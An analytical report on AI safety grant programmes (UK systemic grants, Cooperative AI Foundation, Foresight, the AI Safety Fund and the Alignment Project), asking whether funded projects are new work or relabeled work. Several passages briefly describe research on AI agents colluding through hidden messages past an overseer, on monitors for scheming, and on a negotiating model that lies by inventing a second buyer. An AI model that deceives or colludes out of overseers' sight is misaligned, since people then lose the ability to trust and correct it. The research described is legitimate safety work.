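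There is still a case for calling it systemic, although a prototype for one hiring committee doesn't measure effects across employers. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, the interviewer objects that a badly designed AI would go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang replies with the example of well-meaning parents who decide everything for their child. None of their choices need be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted. With AI, she argues, the same distortion happens at scale. Her argument could extend to recruitment. If thousands of employers use software that settles hard choices in the same way, the same kind of candidate loses everywhere, and no single employer would notice. Measuring that effect would clearly be systemic research.

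Chang's diagnosis of current systems is debatable too. A chatbot can already tell students that neither career is better and that the choice is theirs. The criticism applies better to a common training method, in which a second model gives each answer a single score. Chang calls her work "a very small part" of the alignment problem and expects the remedy to be expensive. The interview took place about a year after the awards, but it includes no results from the recruitment software or the app.

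### Accident investigators and trade unionists

Carl Macrae, a professor of organisational behaviour at Nottingham, received a grant to develop processes for investigating and learning from systemic AI safety incidents. He wants something similar to airliner crash investigations, in which investigators independent of the airline reconstruct what happened, usually without assigning legal blame, and make recommendations to the whole industry.

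An investigation can find causes of a failure that a test of the model can't. If an AI tool for reading X-rays missed a fracture, a tester would measure how often the tool misses fractures. An investigator might find that a software update had started compressing the images, that someone had switched off a warning because it kept interrupting the staff, and that the radiologist who used to check the results no longer worked nights. Other hospitals could have the same three problems, whichever tool they use, so finding them helps show whether society can cope with AI failures.

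Macrae had brought accident investigation into AI safety three years before the institute offered money for it. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) argued that those who govern AI safety should learn from air crash investigators, and mentioned biased diagnostic systems and autonomous vehicles as sources of risk. A strict coder would find that the funded project kept the same question, and would have to decide whether turning the argument into a working process counts as a new method. It probably does, since a proposal to investigate AI accidents leaves open who gets access to the records, what counts as an incident, and what happens to the findings. The funded project doesn't seem to have a public page or publication of its own yet.

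Other researchers' work has since made the subject of Macrae's project slightly less neglected. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and draws lessons for the United States. But a reporting system mainly collects incidents and an investigation explains them, so neither replaces the other.

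Gina Neff's project at Queen Mary University of London, "Work for AI Safety", is about workplaces. Neff is a sociologist who studies how digital technology changes work, so the subject is not new to her. The institute says one of its projects on workers develops training about AI risks for trade union members, and this is very likely Neff's project.

Union training could contribute to AI safety, though an AI evaluator may not see the connection. Suppose scheduling software gives crane operators too little rest between shifts. Staff at each site might notice only a few tired people, but a trained union representative who hears from several sites could recognise the pattern before an accident. To turn this into evidence for a safety case, researchers would need to compare how many real faults workers reported, and how quickly, at sites with and without training. If the project does something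 like this, it is an import that supplies evidence on the premise that evaluations neglect, but it contributes much less if it only teaches people what AI is. It is unclear from the title which description is closer, and her publications since the award have not been checked.

### Agents that cooperate, or don't

Three of the projects study interacting agents, although the funding category was systemic safety. Yali Du at King's College London proposed to evaluate cooperation in systems of generative agents. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen at Edinburgh proposed to study agents in competitive and cooperative games. A team at Leeds led by Syed Zaidi proposed to study strategic decisions among agents in telecoms. The institute says the research in game environments explores how competition or collusion might emerge without anyone designing it.

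Such research can find problems that tests of single agents miss. In a made-up example, five agents share a fishery that holds 100 tonnes of fish. After each season the remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If every agent catches 10 tonnes a season, 50 remain and double to 100, so the fishery lasts indefinitely. If every agent catches 12 tonnes, the stock falls to 40, recovers to 80, falls to 20 and recovers to 40, which is too little for a third catch of 60. An evaluator who watched only one agent would see little danger in its catching 2 extra tonnes a season.

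Du works on multi-agent learning, in which researchers train several programs in a shared environment and study whether they learn to cooperate. The funded project's subject is therefore close to her earlier work. The new element could be generative agents, which act by producing text and can negotiate in ordinary language. That would be a real change of setting, because researchers could observe promises, threats and excuses. Classifying the project as extended, imported or relabeled would require comparing it with her earlier papers. Her publications since the award, like Neff's, have not been checked.

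The three projects are still a reasonable fit for the call. In its examples for applicants, the institute mentioned interactions between two agents, which it called "cooperative AI", and asked how to test theories of collusion in different sectors. The Leeds project has a named sector, telecoms, while the other two study games, which are further from any particular part of society. In 2024 researchers who wanted British public money for multi-agent safety had few other safety calls to choose from, so some may have relabeled in the opposite direction, describing multi-agent work as systemic.

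### Was it model safety under another name?

If the titles are a fair guide, between two and eight of the 20 projects (10% to 40%) study or repair a single model or agent. The two are the projects by Bibi and colleagues and by Hawes and Chang. The six other possible cases, marked with daggers in the table, are the projects on investment, "AI navigation", judicial decisions, information checking, synthetic driving data, and photo location. The remaining twelve study several agents at once, the infrastructure around a model, or organisations and people.

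Even the upper figure probably exaggerates the problem. The institute describes the photo-location project as developing "sociotechnical solutions", which involve people and institutions as well as software, and one of its leads, Jack Stilgoe, studies the relationship between science and society. The title of the synthetic-data project mentions systemic risk and the development of vehicles. If many manufacturers train on images from the same generator, their models may all inherit the same weakness, and different makes of car could fail in the same conditions, such as fog. The project would be systemic if it studied that shared weakness rather than how one car's model performs on synthetic images.

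The institute's guidance also gave applicants a clear example of what it would fund. Training a model to state facts more accurately was out of scope, but helping people to trust legitimate content was in scope even if AI output stayed unreliable. By this standard, the project by Hawes and Chang was out of scope, or at best only partly in scope. The institute funded it anyway, which suggests that it cared more about supporting an unfamiliar idea than about enforcing the distinction. An outsider can't tell whether reviewers noticed the mismatch.

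It is closer to the truth, though too narrow, to say that the call mostly imported established social science and safety engineering. Eight of the 20 projects (40%) study organisations, sectors or the public. Their leads include a security team at the Alan Turing Institute and a scientist at the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Kogias and Haddadi brought in computer security, and Chang brought in philosophy, so ten projects were probably imported from established fields. Some of the interacting-agent projects might count too, since game theory is also an old field.

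These imported methods had reached AI safety before the call. The institute's guidance for applicants cited sociotechnical research on AI from 2023 and safety science from 2022, and Macrae's paper is from 2021. But the methods were still far from the centre of the field. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, presented system safety as an alternative to the "dominance of technocentric approaches", which would be unlikely if the field had already absorbed such methods. The call seems to have paid a much larger group of people to do work that a few were already doing.

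Neither reading gives the share of relabeled projects, because a sociologist who repeats an earlier workplace study under a new title is relabeling just as much as a robustness researcher who does the same. Four projects have more information available than a title, and none of them looks relabeled. The other 16 are undetermined, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to 80%. Someone could narrow that range in a few days by reading the 16 teams' earlier papers.

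### The missing second phase

The first phase used £4 million of an £8.5 million fund, and the UK government said the rest would become available as further phases launched. The AI Safety Institute offered the first grants for exploratory work or proofs of concept, and expected the results to guide its decisions about the second phase. This helps explain the small scale of the projects, since a toy model is a reasonable thing to build in one year if a larger grant may follow.

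There is little sign that another phase of the programme followed. Around June 2025, the AI Security Institute said on its grants page that applications had closed and the 20 projects were under way. It called the programme the first grant scheme it had delivered, and didn't mention a further phase.

The main claim to the contrary comes from Werner, who wrote in a September 2025 update to his post that the government had confirmed a second phase in July, worth £4–4.5 million, and planned to open it in October. He gives no source, and there seems to be no official announcement supporting him. He also credits the first phase with projects on deepfakes in elections and on resilience in energy, but neither subject appears in any of the 20 titles. The second phase probably hasn't taken place, at least under its original name.

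The institute's priorities had changed by the time the projects started. In its October 2024 launch post, *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the institute called advancing the field "critical" and wanted to prepare for rapid adoption of AI over the next two to five years. Applications closed in late November. Ten days after the institute was renamed in February 2025, the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Of the 20 projects, the one on disinformation during security incidents fits that list most naturally, while training for union members doesn't fit it at all.

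The next scheme was the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government tied to the institute's "renewed security focus". A similar amount, £4.5 million, remained in the systemic fund, but there is no public statement that one replaced the other. Societal resilience remained one of the Challenge Fund's four subjects, so the institute reduced its funding for systemic work but did not end it.

Much larger sums then went to alignment. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the first round of the Alignment Project was nearly seven times the size of the first systemic phase, with another round expected in summer 2026. The institute still wanted outsiders, as it had in 2024, but now to work on alignment. According to *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave the keynote at an October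 2025 conference for the Alignment Project, which aims to bring in experts from relevant fields.

The institute doesn't seem to have published an overall account of what the 20 projects achieved. When it announced them, it expected "crucial insights" within 12 months, so most should have finished by the middle of 2026. The institute hoped projects would find promising directions for larger grants, but without a second phase the programme has no such grants to offer. Bibi's group has found other funders for its research on agents. A team that studies how local councils adopt AI may find it harder, because the companies and charities that pay for AI safety research are mostly interested in models.

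## What the multi-agent safety grants funded

The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded research on interacting AI agents since 2021, five years before it helped launch the $10 million multi-agent call. It publishes a paragraph on each grant, which gives a coder much more information than the British list of titles. If its grantees reused earlier work, the most likely sources are fields that have always studied several decision-makers at once, while interpretability and robustness are less likely.

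Game theory studies how people or programs act when the best choice for each depends on what the others do. Social choice studies voting rules and other ways of combining many people's preferences into one decision. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of Yali Du's field, several programs learn by trial and error at once, so each has to adapt while the others are changing.

### Seventeen grants

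The table covers the 12 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had described by December 2024 and five more that it added in July 2025. It leaves out four grants that the foundation had made by then but not yet described. The last three columns are judgements based on the foundation's summaries. The final column shows whether the project would be allowed under the 2026 call's rule against toy settings, a test explained later.

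| Leads | Years | Sum | Main field | AI systems the question needs | Toy-setting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer | 2021–25 | $500,000 | Game theory | Several | Depends |
| Foerster, Schroeder de Witt | 2021–23 | £166,370 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Depends |
| Hadfield-Menell | 2023–24 | $134,175 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Probably fails |
| Khan | 2023 | £10,000 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Probably fails |
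| Halpern | 2023–25 | $123,682 | Game theory | Several | Not affected |
| Barfuss | 2023–25 | €172,000 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Probably fails |
| Jaques, Levine | 2023–25 | $450,000 | Language-model evaluation | One | Not affected |
| Gerstgrasser, Parkes | 2024 | $140,000 | Game theory | Several | Depends |
| Procaccia | 2024–25 | $233,264 | Social choice | One | Not affected |
| Gerstenberg, Sadigh | 2024–25 | $500,000 | Psychology | Several | Depends |
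| Chakraborty, Wellman | 2024–26 | $347,424 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Depends |
| Kleiman-Weiner | 2024–26 | $293,574 | Game theory | Several | Depends |
| Vinitsky | 2024–25 | $150,974 | Multi-agent learning | Several | Depends |
| Doshi-Velez | 2024–27 | $213,707 | Multi-agent learning | One | Not affected |
| Taylor | 2025–26 | £74,344 | Alignment | One | Not affected |
| Hatz | 2025–26 | SEK 639,830 | Peace research | One | Not affected |
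| SIPRI (a peace research institute) | 2025 | SEK 373,000 | Security policy | Several | Not affected |

The 17 grants total about $3.7 million, at $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and ten kronor to the dollar. Twelve of them, with 69% of the money, draw mainly on game theory, social choice or multi-agent learning. Most of the learning projects use games, so another coder might well move a project from one of these three fields to another, but the count would still be twelve. Moving Kleiman-Weiner's and Wellman's projects to evaluation, which is defensible, would reduce it to ten.

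No summary mentions interpretability, and no project is mainly about robustness, although Vinitsky will check whether his agents can resist partners who try to exploit them. Five projects (Hadfield-Menell's, Jaques and Levine's, Wellman's, Kleiman-Weiner's and Hatz's) build benchmarks or other evaluation measures. So the guess about where the material came from is mostly right, as long as it doesn't extend to evaluation.

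The Cooperative AI Foundation says little about the leads' earlier work. Conitzer, Parkes, Procaccia and Wellman were established in computational game theory or social choice long before the foundation existed. In an early announcement, the foundation described Schroeder de Witt's work as mainly multi-agent reinforcement learning and human-AI interaction and, to a lesser extent, climate policy. Hatz teaches peace and conflict research at Uppsala.

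Ariel Procaccia's project applies social choice to AI safety. Most alignment research studies how to make a system do what one person wants, but Procaccia studies what it should do for a group whose members disagree. Suppose Ann rates policy A at 9 and policy B at 4, while Ben rates them at 1 and 4. Adding the ratings favours A, by 10 to 8. But if Ben had used a scale ten times as large, his ratings would be 10 and 40, and B would win by 44 to 19. Nobody can say which scale is right, because there is no common unit for how strongly two people feel. Multiplying the ratings avoids the problem, since B wins on both scales, by 16 to 9 and by 160 to 90. Procaccia is studying this rule, known as Nash welfare, alongside voting methods. The project imports mathematics that is much older than its application to AI safety.

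Relabeling would be hard to detect among researchers like these. The coding procedure described earlier deletes the category's vocabulary from a summary, which works for a robustness team that has added "multi-agent" to its title. But a game theorist can't remove "cooperation" or "several agents" without removing the subject, and would have used the same words in a 2015 paper.

One grant does resemble ordinary alignment research. Mia Taylor, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies whether a model whose training data contains many examples of a certain motive, such as spite, becomes more likely to acquire that motive during later training. She can run the experiment on one model at a time, but a spiteful goal concerns someone else's losses, so the question matters little unless others are present. The grant therefore counts as an extended project if her earlier work used similar methods on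 other goals.

### Four grants in detail

The foundation's first major grant went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, which aims to work out the game theory and decision theory that would help advanced AI agents cooperate. Unlike the players in a textbook, AI agents may be able to read each other's code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Betrayal earns more points whatever the other player does. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other program's code. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself earns 3 points against its copy. If one player rewrites her program to grab the 5, the programs no longer match, so the other program betrays hers and she gets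 1 at most.

Game theorists knew this example well before the laboratory opened, and it isn't evidence of what Conitzer's group found, but it does show why a question about AI agents can need new theory. The grant paid for work imported from game theory, but the work was new in more than its description, because textbook game theory doesn't usually cover how machines might avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. Only Conitzer's earlier papers could show how far he had already taken that question by 2021.

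The laboratory has run workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme as well as doing research. In the 2026 call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners credit earlier works including a 2023 paper by Conitzer and his colleague Oesterheld, published during the grant. The laboratory's main funder was the Center on Emerging Risk Research, which provided $3 million alongside the foundation's $500,000. The foundation's one-seventh share probably made the laboratory somewhat larger rather than determining whether it would exist, unless the bigger funder was waiting for a partner.

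Dylan Hadfield-Menell's contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reused earlier work the most openly. The organisers wrote new scenarios for Melting Pot, an existing suite of tests for multi-agent learning, to measure how well agents cooperate with partners they have never met. For example, an agent might have learned to clean a river with partners who do their share. A test could then place it with partners who never clean and record whether it keeps cleaning, gives up, or finds a way to make them help.

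The contest took place at NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference, and 117 teams made 672 submissions for $10,000 in prizes. The grant came to about $1,150 per team, which is cheap if even a few of those teams went on to study cooperation. The contest's method, question and description were not new. The foundation called it a way to measure cooperative intelligence and named no safety question. Proposing the same contest today as an "evaluation of multi-agent safety" would change only its description.

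Natasha Jaques at the University of Washington and Sergey Levine at Berkeley received $450,000 to study language models that negotiate. They planned a benchmark in which models talk with people, to measure negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the ability to infer what others think. Negotiation can reveal lies that an ordinary honesty test might miss, because a model that answers factual questions truthfully may still lie when a lie earns money. Suppose a model is selling a bicycle for its owner, and the buyer is secretly willing to pay up to £100. The model could get a better price by inventing a second buyer. Researchers can record the price, whether the model lied, and whether it worked out the buyer's limit.

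This grant is the closest of the four to established safety research, because the researchers can test one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation later told applicants that it would generally not fund work on aligning one agent to one human, but that rule wouldn't exclude the bicycle test, since the model doesn't work for the buyer. The grant looks like an extended project with a safety question that was fairly new in 2023, when language models had only recently become good enough at conversation for it to matter. The moral reasoning part is less clearly new. A researcher can test it with a questionnaire and no second party.

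Max Kleiman-Weiner, also at the University of Washington, studies when self-interested agents develop norms that stop them from ruining a shared resource, such as the overfished stock in the earlier example. The foundation names the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, as one of the test environments, but doesn't make clear whether the grant funded GovSim or work that builds on it. The project concentrates on communication. To measure its effect, researchers might run a simulated fishery 50 times with messages between agents and 50 times without. If 30 groups preserve the fish with messages and 10 without, communication has tripled the success rate. The transcripts may show how, perhaps through a promise, a threat or a quota that one agent proposed and the others came to treat as binding.

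Economists have asked this question about people for decades. Asking it about language models is a real change of setting because the agents can talk, and Du's project may also involve a real change. It is less clear whether the question is about safety. An agreement among sellers' agents to keep prices high is also a cooperative norm, and in that case the same experiment would measure collusion. The grant summary mentions only beneficial norms.

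The Cooperative AI Foundation has also made smaller awards through training programmes. It spent $34,147 on two scholars whom Kleiman-Weiner mentored at MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, according to its *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*. Jinyeop Song developed a measure of how much power a language-model agent has. Zora Che studied how accurately models judge what they know and what other models know. Song's question applies to a single agent, and so does the part of Che's about a model's own knowledge. A multi-agent funder can apparently fund single-agent research without anyone misdescribing it.

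### Would the older grants qualify in 2026?

Three of the 17 grants would probably fail the rule against toy settings, which requires a credible route from simple games to realistic environments. The first funded Hadfield-Menell's contest, which scored agents in Melting Pot's small game worlds. The second funded Akbir Khan's tests of opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its moves partly to steer what the others learn. He extended the method from simple games to more complex ones. The third funded Wolfram Barfuss's study of learning agents in large public-goods games, where every player is tempted to let the others pay for something they all use. That study led to a paper that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had accepted by the end of 2024, so research that fails this rule can still be good.

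For seven others, the answer depends on details missing from the summaries. Eugene Vinitsky evaluates his agents in Welfare Diplomacy, which involves negotiation and alliances and is far richer than the prisoner's dilemma, but is still a game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes study what happens when one agent commits to a strategy and the rest respond. They promised applications to "economic environments", which could mean anything from a toy auction to a realistic market. Kleiman-Weiner would have to explain how a result about simulated fishing carries over to agents that manage real money.

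The remaining seven don't rely on toy settings, but several would fail for other reasons. SIPRI's study of agents and international security isn't technical. Finale Doshi-Velez is building a tool to support human negotiators in humanitarian crises, but the call excludes AI that helps humans cooperate. Taylor's experiments train and test only one model.

The three failures do not look like relabeled projects, since all three began in 2023, three years before the rule, and their summaries plainly describe games as games. The more natural explanation is that the field moved toward language models. In 2021, there were no deployed agents with tools and bank accounts to study. Of the seven grants that began in 2023 or earlier, one has a summary that mentions language models, compared with three of the ten that began later. That is a weak trend on its own, but all three junior researchers whom the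 foundation describes in its account of the training programmes also worked on language models. The foundation's second contest, in 2024, used Concordia, a library in which language models play characters in a simulated society.

A movement like this makes relabeling easier from now on. A laboratory that has run public-goods games with simple learning programs since 2020 could replace the programs with language models, call them "autonomous economic agents", give them no way to talk, and count their contributions as before. The proposal would look up to date, but the researchers would see almost nothing they couldn't have seen in 2020. Reviewers who only check whether a project uses language models will miss this.

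The foundation's own vocabulary has also been shifting. Only two of the 12 summaries in its first list clearly name a danger from AI (Conitzer's, and Jaques and Levine's), compared with three of the five in its second (Taylor's, Hatz's and SIPRI's). Part of the difference comes from the projects themselves, because Hatz's project measures AI's capacity for coercion and its summary could hardly avoid mentioning harm. Still, the foundation set out to make AI better at cooperating, and it is now co-funding a call that requires a clear safety motivation for any work on capabilities. A multi-agent learning group that kept doing the same research would have to describe it differently to stay eligible.

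### Two other portfolios

The Foresight Institute names eight grantees in its multi-agent programme but doesn't say how much any of them received. It lists seven distinct project descriptions, some of them more than once. Across all its programmes, the institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, in grants that typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000.

Five of the seven projects need several agents. In one, researchers test whether agents can collude through hidden messages while a hostile overseer watches. Another uses active inference, a theory of how organisms act on their predictions about the world, to model groups of agents with limited reasoning power. The other three are a simulation of a world with several competing AI systems, a study of how such a world could be safe, and a set of benchmarks inspired by biology.

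Two of the projects don't fit the category as well. One applicant asked the Foresight Institute for money to study embedded agency, the situation of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. A program that plays an ordinary computer game can't open the file that holds its score, but an embedded agent might, and might also change the code that makes its decisions. This is an old question in alignment theory and needs only one agent. The applicant didn't claim otherwise, so any mismatch arose when the institute filed the project under multi-agent security, possibly before it wrote its current rule against proposals from outside the area. The seventh project maintains a web application for workshops in which officials and executives act out the development of advanced AI, so the interactions it supports are between people.

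The AI Safety Fund, by contrast, never created a multi-agent category. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in 2023 with several philanthropic partners. In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that had received over $5 million in total. The average grant was at least $450,000, roughly twice the median grant at the Cooperative AI Foundation. The calls for proposals covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content.

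The Frontier Model Forum published only the titles of the 11 projects, and judging by those, two need several agents. The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on "Scalable, Decentralized Oversight for Multi-Agent Networks", and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of language-model agents. Toronto's question is close to Kleiman-Weiner's, since a norm that nobody enforces may not last. Three other projects evaluate or monitor agents one at a time. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming (an agent secretly pursuing its own goals) without access to the agent's inner workings. The University of Illinois measures the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers, and SecureBio tests whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FAR.AI is studying attacks on language models. The other five projects are about biology,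 industrial control systems and the performance of people who use AI tools.

| Portfolio | Projects | Need several AI agents | Study one AI system | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation, to July 2025 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| Foresight Institute, multi-agent security | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 cohort | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The teams that evaluate single agents had no reason to call their work multi-agent, because the fund had asked for agent evaluation and paid well for it. If anything, the two multi-agent teams were under pressure to relabel, since they presumably had to present their research as agent evaluation to fit one of the four calls. The game-playing projects among the British systemic grants may have faced the same pressure. This suggests that a new funding category can reduce misdescription by people who already work in it, while tempting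 others to misdescribe their work to qualify.

### Did the grants change what people worked on?

The Cooperative AI Foundation prioritises improvements over the next 10–20 years that would have been unlikely without its support. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, concedes that it is too early to tell whether its work meets that standard. Many of the funded projects hadn't finished by the end of 2024, so the foundation mainly reports its activities and why it expects them to help.

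Those activities included awarding £657,000 in new grants in 2024 and selecting 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applications. Of the people who attended the foundation's summer school, 74% said it had made them more motivated to work in cooperative AI, and most participants in a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations. Both groups had chosen to attend and were answering the organisation that had invited them. Tilli does not estimate what they or the grantees would have done otherwise.

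The foundation could roughly estimate the fellowship's effect by following up with the 134 applicants it turned down. If 90% of the fellows and 80% of the rejected applicants were still working on cooperative AI after two years, the fellowship would have kept one or two of the 16 fellows in the field. Even that would probably be an overestimate, since the foundation chose the applicants who seemed most committed.

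The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places and calls this a 35% increase on the first cohort. However, 240 is 60% more than the first cohort's 150, so the foundation may have counted differently in the two years.

Some of the 14 new fellows are newcomers, and others have close links to earlier grants. Jakob Foerster, whose Oxford laboratory received one of the first two grants, supervises two of them, and Procaccia and Doshi-Velez jointly supervise a third. This mix is desirable if the aim is to build a field, but it also means that money for new researchers partly supports established groups. Other fellows come from statistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. Aashiq Muhamed, a student at Carnegie Mellon, uses interpretability to look for the internal mechanisms behind collusion between agents,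 which is close to a textbook case of an extended project. Interpretability therefore entered the foundation's portfolio through a student rather than a large grant.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also applies its neglectedness test to the next round of fellows, according to its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*. But the fellowship no longer covers tuition or living costs. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus some smaller benefits, and students must already have other funding for their doctorate. That amount might persuade someone to add a second agent to an experiment, but it is unlikely to decide whether they do research at all.

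Among the larger grants, additionality is hardest to judge where the recipients were already prominent. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques now advise the foundation, and Khan is an affiliate. Together their projects received nearly a third of the $3.7 million. They may have taken these roles after the awards, and outside reviewers have played an important part in assessing advisers' applications since 2025 at the latest. A foundation in a field this small would struggle to find experts who were neither potential advisers nor potential grantees. But well-known researchers have more funders to choose from, so the same grant probably changes less for them than for someone like Hatz, the first recipient of the foundation's early-career award.

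### The winners of the 2026 call

Applications for the $10 million multi-agent call closed on 8 August 2026, and the funders expected to notify applicants in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation hadn't named any recipients on its blog by October, and no other list seems to be public, so nobody outside the funders can yet sort the funded projects into relabeled, extended, imported and new.

The call has two tiers, one for exploratory projects of up to $300,000 and one for projects of $300,000 to $1 million. At the maximum award, $10 million would fund 33 small projects or ten large ones. The call could spend more than twice as much in one round as the foundation spent on the 17 grants in the table. Some of those 17 teams will presumably have applied, and their proposals would be the easiest to code because the foundation has already published a description of what each team was doing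 before the rules changed.

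## Long deployments and the general alignment calls

No funder seems to have reserved money for long-deployment safety, so there are no funded projects to sort into relabeled and new work. Researchers who study the subject have to compete in funding calls meant for other work, including general calls for alignment research, which have no new category for applicants to fit.

### What can change in six months

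Suppose an online shop puts an AI agent in charge of refunds. The developer tests it for a week and finds that it follows the shop's rules. Six months later, the agent has saved several thousand notes about past decisions. A few dozen accurately record that a manager approved a late refund, but together they have led the agent to treat lateness as unimportant, in effect changing one of the shop's rules.

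Meanwhile, the developer has replaced the model, and the payments company has changed the refund tool. The old tool rejected any refund above £500, so the agent never had to check the amount. The new tool pays whatever the agent requests. The model, the tool and the memory could each pass a separate test, and the shop would still lose money because the agent's notes rely on a safeguard that no longer exists.

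A researcher would have to test the aged agent with the new parts. Suppose a fresh agent breaks the rules in 0.1% of tasks with either model, and the six-month-old agent does so in 0.3% of tasks with the old model. The developer might reasonably expect 0.3% after the update as well. If the true figure is 2%, the developer can find that out only by testing the old memory with the new model. Developers usually have a reason to skip that test, because they would first need to keep an agent running for six months.

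Customers also change their behavior. Once a few discover that mentioning a bereavement gets them a refund, others copy them, and the agent starts getting requests that were rare during the test. Researchers therefore need a fresh agent for comparison, as in the earlier study of memory and weekly violations.

### Failures too rare for a short test

Some failures were there from the start but happen too seldom for a short test to catch. If an agent fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that a test of n tasks finds no failure is

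(1 − p)^n

The table uses a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Chance of seeing no failure | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | Practically zero | 100 |

A 1,000-task test would miss this failure about nine times in ten, yet the shop should expect about 100 failures in a million tasks. A clean result on 1,000 tasks is weak evidence in general, because at the usual 95% confidence it only rules out failure rates above about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million tasks.

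This is an argument for more testing, but not necessarily longer testing, since a developer could run 30,000 separate tasks in parallel in a day. Duration matters when the chance of failure depends on how long the agent has been running. If a fault appears only after an agent has saved 5,000 notes, testing fresh agents on a million separate tasks will not reveal it.

Memory can also make failures cluster. A million tasks might be split evenly among 1,000 agents, with all 100 failures coming from one agent that saved a bad note. The average rate is still 1 in 10,000, but testing one agent on 1,000 tasks would now miss the problem 99.9% of the time.

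Rare failures are easy to mistake for drift. An agent that handles 100 tasks a day and fails once in 10,000 will work for 100 days, on average, before its first failure. To the shop, this looks like an agent that was safe for three months and then went wrong, although nothing about it has changed. Researchers could check for drift by giving the same tasks to an old agent and a fresh one, but they would need roughly 235,000 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate had doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

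Better statistics can reduce these numbers. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes a grant to Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta for measuring the rates of failures too rare for ordinary testing ever to observe. She plans to use standard tools for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. One such tool is importance sampling, though she may choose another. It involves testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correcting the estimate. If one refund request in 1,000 mentions a bereavement and the agent mishandles 10% of those, its failure rate from this cause is 1 in 10,000. Testing 1,000 bereavement requests would produce about 100 failures, compared with an expected 0.1 from 1,000 requests chosen at random.

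The researcher has to know which requests are dangerous, and the correction assumes that customers keep sending them at the same rate. If bereavement requests rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 over six months, failures become ten times as common even though the agent hasn't changed. So Jiang's project could help with long deployments, but she would also have to measure how the mix of requests changes.

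### No call of its own

None of the calls in the table near the beginning reserved money for long-deployment safety. The AI Security Institute doesn't mention the topic when describing the systemic grants and the Challenge Fund on its grants page, nor is it among the four subjects the Frontier Model Forum lists for the AI Safety Fund. This finding does not cover Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI or the technical safety call of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and either could be an exception.

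The closest thing to a request for work on long deployments is in the 2026 multi-agent call, where Schmidt Sciences and its partners ask for testbeds in which agents interact "over extended periods" with realistic memory systems. A year-long study of one refund agent would still be out of scope, because it would involve no other agents.

The Alignment Project comes close in a different way. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda for the call, lists as one danger that a model does well in training but acts unsafely when its inputs change. Inputs change over a long deployment, but they can also change on the first day.

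Grants may also be too short. The AI Security Institute recommended 6 to 24 months for most Alignment Project grants, but only 4 to 6 months for the ones it pays for directly. Researchers on a five-month project can't watch an agent for six months, but they can simulate it. An agent that gets 100 requests a day would receive about 18,000 in six months, and a computer can send that many in a few days. This would work for studying accumulated memory, but less well for studying customers who learn from each other, because someone has to guess in advance what they will learn.

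Companies have a commercial reason to notice when their agents get worse, but much less reason to publish the records this research needs. If the category ever gets its own funding call, access to these records may be more useful to applicants than the funding.

### What the Alignment Project funded

The Alignment Project is the best general call to compare with the new categories because it is recent, large and run by the same institute as the systemic grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* confirms that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

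The success rate was at most 7.5%, close to the systemic call's roughly 7%, but the grants were much larger. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards totalling over £27 million, which makes the average grant about £450,000, compared with at most £200,000 for a systemic project. If the earlier arithmetic about applicants is right, grants of this size should have made changing direction more attractive.

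It was also a large sum for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight research in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and also Transformer's main funder.

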